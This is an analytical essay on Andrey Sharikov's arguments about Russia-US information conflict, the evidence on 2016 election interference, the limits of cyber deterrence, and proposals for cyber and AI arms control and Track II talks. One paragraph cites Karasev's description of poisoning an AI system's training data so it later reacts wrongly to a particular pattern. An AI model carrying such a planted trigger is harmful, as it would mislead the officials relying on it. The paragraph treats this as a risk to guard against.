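Sharikov's "collectivist" category is also close to circular. He says that countries with authoritarian traditions tend to adopt collectivist information policies, then uses collectivism to explain why Russia controls information. Psychologists often class Japan and Taiwan as collectivist societies, but neither government controls the internet as Russia's does.

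Sharikov presents the long dispute at the United Nations as "very clear evidence" that the disagreement is older and deeper than the current conflict. He writes that for twenty years neither the United States nor Europe supported Russia's annual resolutions on information security. But the General Assembly adopted the first one without a vote in 1998. The United States began voting against them in 2005, when European governments still voted in favour, and in 2010 it co-sponsored one. The two countries did disagree, but their positions changed with politics more than his account suggests.

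The desire of Russia's rulers to stay in power explains the timing better. In his 2018 article, Sharikov recalled Lenin's advice that revolutionaries must hold the telephone and telegraph at any cost, because whoever controlled communications had the advantage. The internet has given much of that advantage to protesters, so a government that fears protests has good reason to restrict it, whatever the national culture. The Maryland paper has plenty of support for this explanation. Sharikov writes there that Russia's leaders made their choices to preserve the power of the political and economic elite, and that officials do not treat state-controlled media as possible sources of "fake news". Many Russians evaded the restrictions, and even some officials kept using LinkedIn after it was blocked.

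Sharikov also calls Russia an "imitational democracy", with elections and other formal procedures but no real competition. He goes too far in writing that no opposition candidate had ever been allowed to run under Putin, since the liberals Grigory Yavlinsky and Ksenia Sobchak both stood in 2018. The authorities did keep Alexei Navalny, Putin's most prominent opponent, off the ballot. This description of Russia weakens Sharikov's cultural explanation, because a government that fakes competition is protecting itself.

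Culture, or at least law, explains more about the American side. Sharikov notes that American prosecutors could not charge the trolls over the content of their posts, because the Constitution protects political speech, so they brought charges over false and stolen identities. He is also right that many Americans see their support for foreign civil society as morally different from what Russia did, and so dismiss Russian complaints as posturing.

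The argument from misunderstanding is less convincing for Russia. The Russian government had warned for years that foreign information could destabilise a country, so the troll campaign was hostile by the government's own definition. Sharikov adds that the trolls' methods resembled those the government used at home. People who run fake accounts against their own opposition know their purpose, and the Russians who ran them in America took care to hide their identities.

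### Evidence on the 2016 operation

Sharikov wrote that no official document had "publicly provided hard evidence" that top-level Russian officials authorised or ran the information campaign. This claim is defensible only if read very narrowly, and assessing it requires separating the evidence about the troll accounts from the evidence about the stolen emails.

In February 2018 the American special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged 13 Russians and three companies over the troll operation. The indictment traced the Internet Research Agency's funding to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin, and accused no senior official. No trial took place, though Sharikov says that Mueller "launched a trial" against Prigozhin. In March 2020 the Justice Department dropped its case against two of Prigozhin's companies.

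The evidence of state involvement in the hacking was much stronger. In July 2018 Mueller charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with stealing and releasing the Democrats' emails. Two of the accused commanded the units involved. Prosecutors said the officers invented "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, to publish stolen documents. No court has tested the indictment, but it still makes Sharikov's phrase "if the interference was a state-sponsored attack" look evasive. He himself calls the accused "servicemen", and he interprets Putin's offer in Helsinki to let Americans watch their interrogation as tacitly acknowledging that they existed and might be connected with Russia's offensive cyber capabilities.

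American intelligence agencies had concluded by January 2017 that Putin ordered the influence campaign. In 2019 the Senate Intelligence Committee, then under Republican control, found that the Kremlin had directed the troll company's work. In August 2020, a month before Sharikov's paper, it found that Putin had ordered the hacking and leaking of the emails. The committee blacked out much of the supporting intelligence, so Sharikov could still say that the public had not seen the proof. But he cites an earlier volume of the committee's report and leaves out these findings, which gives readers the false impression that Putin's role was entirely unsettled.

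After years of denials, Prigozhin said in November 2022 that he had interfered in American elections and would do so again. In February 2023 he said he had founded the Internet Research Agency and run it for a long time. He was seeking publicity for his mercenary force, Wagner, but his statements fit the documents in the American case. They establish that he was behind the trolls but do not show that Putin gave the order. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023.

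The United States responded to all this with measures well short of war, mainly sanctions, expulsions and indictments, followed by the 2018 operation against the troll company. Sharikov feared that a later case could be worse. The United States had classed election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, and its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a significant non-nuclear attack on infrastructure. Russia's nuclear policy of June 2020, as he summarised it, allowed nuclear use against an attack that threatened the country's sovereignty and integrity, and Russian officials often say that American information policy poses such a threat.

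Sharikov's summary made the Russian threshold for nuclear use sound lower than it was. The 2020 text allowed nuclear use in response to attacks with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. In November 2024, Putin lowered the threshold for conventional aggression to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. This is close to Sharikov's wording, but the provision still refers to aggression with conventional weapons. Neither version treats propaganda as grounds for a nuclear strike.

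### Propaganda, espionage, leaks and sabotage

Sharikov's most practical suggestion is that officials distinguish between several kinds of conduct, instead of calling them all cyberattacks, and discuss which ones each country could tolerate.

| Conduct | Sharikov's view | Example from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Often legal, but foreigners may not pay for American political advertisements | Troll accounts |
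| Espionage | Routine for both countries | Theft of Democratic emails |
| Leaks of stolen or falsified material | More clearly unacceptable | Publication of the emails through WikiLeaks |
| Sabotage of voter records, polling or counting | The most outrageous, at least to Americans | No evidence of changed votes |

These distinctions would make a negotiation more honest. In 2017 Trump and Putin agreed to work towards a promise not to meddle in each other's elections, but they never created the planned working group. If they had signed a general promise, they would have immediately disagreed about what it covered. In 2018 a commission of the upper house of the Russian parliament listed ten kinds of foreign interference, including education, support for non-governmental organisations, media coverage and efforts to discredit the Russian Orthodox Church. Moscow could have demanded an end to American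 grants while denying that it had any trolls or hackers to restrain. Sharikov hoped that each side would at least acknowledge the other's fears, without admitting guilt or accepting that the two countries' conduct was morally equal.

The categories are harder to apply while an operation is under way. The theft of the Democratic emails looked like ordinary espionage until the leaks began. According to the July 2018 indictment, GRU officers also broke into a state election board's website and stole information on about 500,000 voters. An intelligence service might want such records for research, but it could also use them to plan the sabotage that Sharikov put in the worst category. The officials who discovered the theft could not tell which purpose the thieves had.

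## Proposals for cyber and AI arms control, and the unofficial talks behind them

Sharikov argued that nuclear deterrence applies poorly to cyberspace, partly because a government that cannot tell who broke into a network, or why, will find it hard to deter the next intruder. He proposed a form of arms control instead, and worked on the idea with American experts in unofficial talks.

### Why cyberattacks are hard to deter

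In a Valdai essay of November 2020, Sharikov described four differences between cyber and nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent even a single attack, but cyberattacks happen every day, by some estimates millions of them. A nuclear power can prove its strength with tests, whereas a country that demonstrates a cyberweapon shows its rival which flaw to repair. The victim of a cyberattack may not know whether it came from a government, its proxies or criminals. Finally, negotiators can roughly balance two nuclear arsenals by counting warheads and launchers, but cyberspace has nothing comparable to count.

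The first reason is the weakest. In his half of the 2021 paper with Zabierek and colleagues, Sharikov cites a report that the Pentagon blocks 36 million attempts a day to breach its systems by email. That figure doesn't show whether Russia is deterred from blacking out an American city. Threats may still deter rare, severe attacks even if they fail to stop petty intrusions, and Washington relies on this. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, wrote in *International Security in Cyberspace* (2020) that a cyberattack with physical effects comparable to a major conventional attack could be grounds for a nuclear response.

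Sharikov's point about demonstrations is stronger. Oleg Shakirov of the PIR Center, in *Кто придёт с кибермечом* ("Who comes with a cyber sword", 2020), describes how US Cyber Command uploads foreign hackers' malware to VirusTotal, a website where security companies share malicious code. The companies can then block it, and the hackers lose their weapon. But a country can advertise its skill without revealing its code, as Cyber Command has done by talking fairly openly about Glowing Symphony, an operation that disrupted the Islamic State group's online propaganda.

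Shakirov also distinguishes between deterring an attacker by threatening punishment and doing so by protecting a country so well that an attack seems pointless. He finds that American policy leans towards punishment, while Russian official documents describe mostly protection. Russian officials do hint at punishment, however. In 2019 the diplomat Andrei Krutskikh warned that whoever came to Russia with a cyber sword would die by it. Sharikov quotes the same remark and thinks the Russian position is partly an attempt to apply mutual assured destruction to cyberspace, which he considers unworkable. Shakirov is more cautious and says there is too little evidence to judge which approach works.

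### The ABM Treaty as a model

Sharikov's alternative draws on the ABM Treaty, under which the two countries stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles. In the 2018 *Bulletin* essay, he suggested that policymakers and engineers look for similar vulnerabilities that could prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks. He wanted strategic arms talks to cover cyber incidents and AI, and each side to promise not to attack certain critical infrastructure.

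The following year he made the plan more specific in a shorter version, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*. The EastWest Institute published it, as did the forecasting company Stratfor (2019) on 30 May. It proposed that the Russian and American leaders jointly declare that they had no intention of using cyber or AI technologies to attack each other's critical infrastructure, such as nuclear command and control. Together with China, they would also consider publishing the conditions under which they would or would not use cyberweapons.

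The proposal in Sharikov's Valdai essay leaves out AI but would require more of Moscow. He wrote that arms control talks would become possible if Russia recognised cyberweapons as a class of weapon. The two sides could then discuss a threshold of war, the point at which a cyberattack justifies a military response, and publish parts of their cyber doctrines as they do with nuclear strategy. This was a criticism of Russian policy, because Moscow could not negotiate limits on weapons it denied having. In October 2020 the Russian ambassador in Washington was still saying that Russia, unlike the United States, conducted no offensive cyber operations.

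Publishing doctrine is probably the most practical of these ideas, because a government can say what it would treat as an act of war without revealing any code. Russia's nuclear policy lists the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, but Shakirov found nothing as precise in Russia's documents on information security. However, an adversary could also use a clear threshold to work out how far it can safely go.

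The ABM analogy works only in part. In the Valdai essay, Sharikov's "artificial vulnerability" amounts to less secrecy about military cyber forces. He did not mean that countries should leave their computers open to attack, which would be a terrible rule because any competent criminal can exploit a hole in a network, whereas only a few governments could exploit a gap in Moscow's missile defences. He could have drawn a closer parallel between the treaty, which helped to ensure that retaliation would get through, and a ban on attacking nuclear command and control, which would help to ensure that leaders could order it. But the treaty limited defences and the ban would limit attacks, so the treaty's success is weak evidence that the ban would work.

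### Verification and the no-attack pledge

The ABM Treaty was also much easier to check. It allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Satellites could photograph the silos and the large radars. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

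Malware fits on a memory stick, and anyone who has it can copy it in seconds. To prove that it had no malware aimed at American command posts, Russia would have to open its intelligence services' computers to American inspectors, and even then the inspectors could not rule out a copy somewhere else. Sharikov knew this but never settled on how to deal with it. In 2018 he called the problem of verification "nearly impossible". In the EastWest Institute version he repeated the point but wrote that an agreement should include verification anyway because it was crucial. By the Valdai essay he was willing to accept an agreement "at least as a declaration".

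He thought a declaration would still have been useful because it would help to identify attackers. In the *Bulletin* essay, he answered the false-data scenario by arguing that if both governments had promised to spare certain targets and someone attacked one, leaders would have "at least some guarantee" that the attack was not official. They could then punish the real culprits without risking a nuclear war.

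The inference depends on how much officials trust the pledge. Suppose that American officials find malware in a warning system and, with no pledge in place, see a 60 per cent chance that Moscow is responsible. If they believe that a pledge would make Moscow only a quarter as likely to attempt such an attack, their estimate should fall to about 27 per cent. If they believe that Moscow would sign and carry on as before, it should stay at 60. A trusted pledge would also give governments a reason to break it in secret, since they could expect the victim to blame someone else.

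Any such promise would be hardest to keep in a crisis. In the more serious crisis in Schneider's wargame, most teams that had a cyberweapon used it. Those players had made no such promise, but the result suggests how much leaders would give up by keeping one.

In the 2021 paper, Sharikov improved the proposal by suggesting "any sort of breach" of nuclear command and control as a red line. His American co-authors likewise wanted to rule out even espionage against some nuclear systems. A victim would then not have to guess whether an intruder had come to spy or to attack, because any intrusion would break the rule. But both countries would lose a source of intelligence about the weapons they fear most, and neither could be sure that the other had stopped.

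Sharikov's proposals contain little about AI. In the *Bulletin* essay, he wanted governments to keep total control of military AI research while making it as transparent as possible to the public. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could help guide the research. The first law forbids robots to harm humans, which rules out most weapons. Total government control also looks unrealistic now that companies such as Anthropic build the models that find software flaws.

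In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), Pavel Karasev, a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes how someone could plant bad examples in the data used to train an AI system, so that it later reacts wrongly to a particular pattern. The pledge might not cover this kind of attack. If the data came from outside, the attacker might not have to enter the command network.

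### Objections from Washington and Moscow

Ford thought that traditional arms control could not work in cyberspace, because any definition of a cyberweapon would be too broad or too narrow. For example, a ban on software that finds flaws would deprive defenders of a tool they need, while a ban on finished malware would not cover the stolen passwords and unpatched flaws that make an attack possible. Nobody had devised a way to verify a ban, either. Ford also accused Russia and China of using the language of arms control to legitimise "oppressive controls over the political content of Internet communications".

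Sharikov quotes this passage in the Valdai essay but hardly answers it. He says that the two countries have different priorities, and that Ford refuses to discuss offensive cyber capabilities while admitting that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The second point is fair, because if a cyberattack can start a nuclear war, the United States has a strong interest in discussing which attacks might do so.

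Ford's charge about censorship applies to Russia's official proposals, since the 2011 Russian draft convention treated foreign psychological campaigns as a threat, but not to a promise not to interfere with nuclear command and control, which has nothing to do with political content. Such a promise also avoids much of the problem of definition, because it specifies targets and can cover any means of attacking them, though Ford's objection about verification still applies. Ford supported voluntary rules of responsible behaviour, so his position was closer to Sharikov's declaration than either man's rhetoric suggests.

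In the 2021 paper, Sharikov proposed splitting the talks in two to keep the argument over content away from nuclear risks. A military track would cover the threats the countries pose to each other, and a diplomatic track would cover shared problems such as crime. He wanted Moscow to stop refusing to discuss cyber operations as a military matter, and Washington to soften its language and talk without preconditions. His American co-authors, who wrote their half without consulting him, set five conditions for negotiations, including agreed standards for attribution and signs of good faith that required sacrifice. They doubted that Washington could trust a government that denied operations the United States considered well established.

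Karasev would instead begin with threats from third parties to nuclear command and missile defence systems, for three reasons. He considers the existing UN norms weak because they are not binding and governments have never agreed how to apply them. Tools for cyberattack also spread almost without control. Finally, existing methods cannot identify an attacker quickly enough for a country that might launch its missiles on warning.

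This is politically easier than Sharikov's military track, because neither government would have to admit to targeting the other. But it would do little about Russia's fear of an American attack on its nuclear command, and officials who shared details of third-party threats might reveal their own weaknesses to their main rival.

The two governments also disagree about attribution. According to Shakirov, Washington sees publicly naming the attacker as a form of deterrence, while Moscow sees such accusations as poorly proven and a possible pretext for aggression. Karasev shares the Russian worry. Sharikov wanted the two countries to agree on a detailed procedure for attribution, with help from private companies. Without one, they could not agree on whether anyone had broken a pledge.

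### The 2013 hotline and Track II

The two governments had already created a way to ask each other about suspicious activity. At a G8 summit in June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on a cyber hotline, a working group and exchanges of information about threats. Most of this cooperation stopped after Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, but the hotline survived. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. Shakirov reports that officials in Washington were disappointed that the arrangements had not prevented the interference. A hotline cannot stop deliberate interference, but it would be more useful in Sharikov's false-data scenario, where each government has a reason to help explain the incident.

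With most official contacts suspended, experts continued to meet in unofficial (Track II) talks. Sharikov's main contribution was the May 2017 brief he wrote with McConnell and colleagues, which came out of meetings between the Russian International Affairs Council and the EastWest Institute. The talks still had some ties to government. Russia's foreign ministry is one of the council's founders, and the council's *Russia-US Cybersecurity Dialogue* page lists proposals for government departments among the project's aims.

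The brief contains separate essays by Sharikov and Bruce McConnell, followed by joint recommendations. In his own essay, Sharikov proposed four fields of cooperation:

- *Cybercrime.* Police forces would share information, investigate incidents together and help to prosecute offenders.
- *Terrorism online.* Civil society groups would track recruitment and propaganda, pass information to intelligence agencies and perhaps build a joint database.
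- *Military doctrine.* The governments would publish rules for using offensive cyber capabilities and bring their policies on protecting critical infrastructure closer together.
- *Internet governance.* The two countries would keep discussing universal rules, with special attention to security.

Sharikov thought the theft of the Democratic Party's emails was a suitable case for joint investigation. The problem is that GRU officers were later indicted for it, so a joint inquiry would have made the suspects' own government a partner. His essay also claimed that Russian society was ideologically closer to Western democracy than ever, a strange claim to make in 2017 and one that does not appear in the joint recommendations.

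The joint text calls for agreed terminology, faster exchange of information, regular tests of the system for warning each other of dangerous activity, and a bilateral agreement to prevent incidents. It also records that Russian and American experts agreed that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure. That idea appeared in the joint text 17 months before Sharikov's *Bulletin* essay. The experts admitted that the terms were unclear and suggested comparing the two countries' lists of critical infrastructure for overlap.

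Other groups worked on the same problems. By 2014 the EastWest Institute and a Moscow State University institute had agreed on definitions of 40 terms, including "cyberspace" and "information space". The Elbe Group, which brings together retired American and Russian generals and intelligence officials, declared its opposition in 2019 to creating or using weapons to attack critical infrastructure. Sharikov also took part in a podcast that the Wilson Center lists as *Do Russia and the United States speak the same language on Cyber?*

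These talks produced wording that diplomats could have used, but there is little sign that they changed policy. Six years after the experts defined "cyberspace", Shakirov noted that Russian official documents still did not use the word. In the EastWest Institute essay, Sharikov recommended Track II talks mainly because relations were too bad for anything else, which suggests they could not achieve much.

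### What happened after 2020

The Carnegie Endowment's *An 'Act of War?'* (2020) called for consultations on basic rules to avoid a dangerous crisis. Sharikov expected that a Democratic victory in 2020 would make productive dialogue more likely. But a month after the Valdai essay, American officials discovered that hackers had entered several government agencies through SolarWinds software, and blamed Russia. The United States imposed sanctions in April 2021, partly in response to the hack, and Sharikov feared that they would greatly reduce Russia's interest in talks.

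This time he was too pessimistic. Six days after his paper came out on 10 June, Biden and Putin met in Geneva and agreed to set up a cyber working group, as the Center for the National Interest's *Can the US and Russia Agree on Cyber Rules?* (2021) records. Biden also gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted off limits to attack. This resembled Sharikov's list of forbidden targets, but it was an American demand and Putin made no matching pledge. The political scientist Joseph Nye, replying to the 2021 paper, wrote that such rules would never be perfect and needed a regular process for warnings and negotiation.

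The talks dealt largely with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. In January 2022 Russian police arrested members of REvil, a gang that had attacked American companies, and said they had acted at Washington's request. The arrests gave some support to Sharikov, who had been more hopeful than his American co-authors about cooperation against crime. Weeks later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022 a senior official of Russia's Security Council said that the United States had left the talks and closed the channel. Sharikov had hoped that a separate track could protect the most important cyber issues from other disputes, but it could not protect them from the war.

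The invasion did bear out one prediction in the Valdai essay, that governments in an armed conflict would use cyberattacks alongside conventional forces. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, an attack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. It also cut off remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

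Nuclear arms control, the model for Sharikov's proposals, has largely collapsed. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. Biden and Putin extended it in February 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, warned in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) of a more dangerous era without new restraints. An agreement on code, which satellites cannot see, looks unlikely any time soon if Washington and Moscow cannot keep limits even on missiles.

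The United Nations has made more progress on cyber norms, though only voluntary ones. In March 2021 all members, including Russia and the United States, backed a report reaffirming 11 norms, one of which says that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. In July 2025 both countries joined a consensus to create a permanent UN forum on the subject. They still disagree on binding rules. When the UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia had first proposed, opened for signature in October 2025, Russia signed it and the United States did not.

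The United States and Russia both voted against a recent UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

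They also opposed a milder resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, but the American delegation objected that it might lead to centralised global control of a critical technology.

Opposing resolution 80/23 does not mean that either government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. American policy already promised human control, and in November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should decide on nuclear use. Human control also differs from the safeguard Sharikov proposed, because it keeps a person in charge of the decision but does not stop an intruder from giving that person false data.
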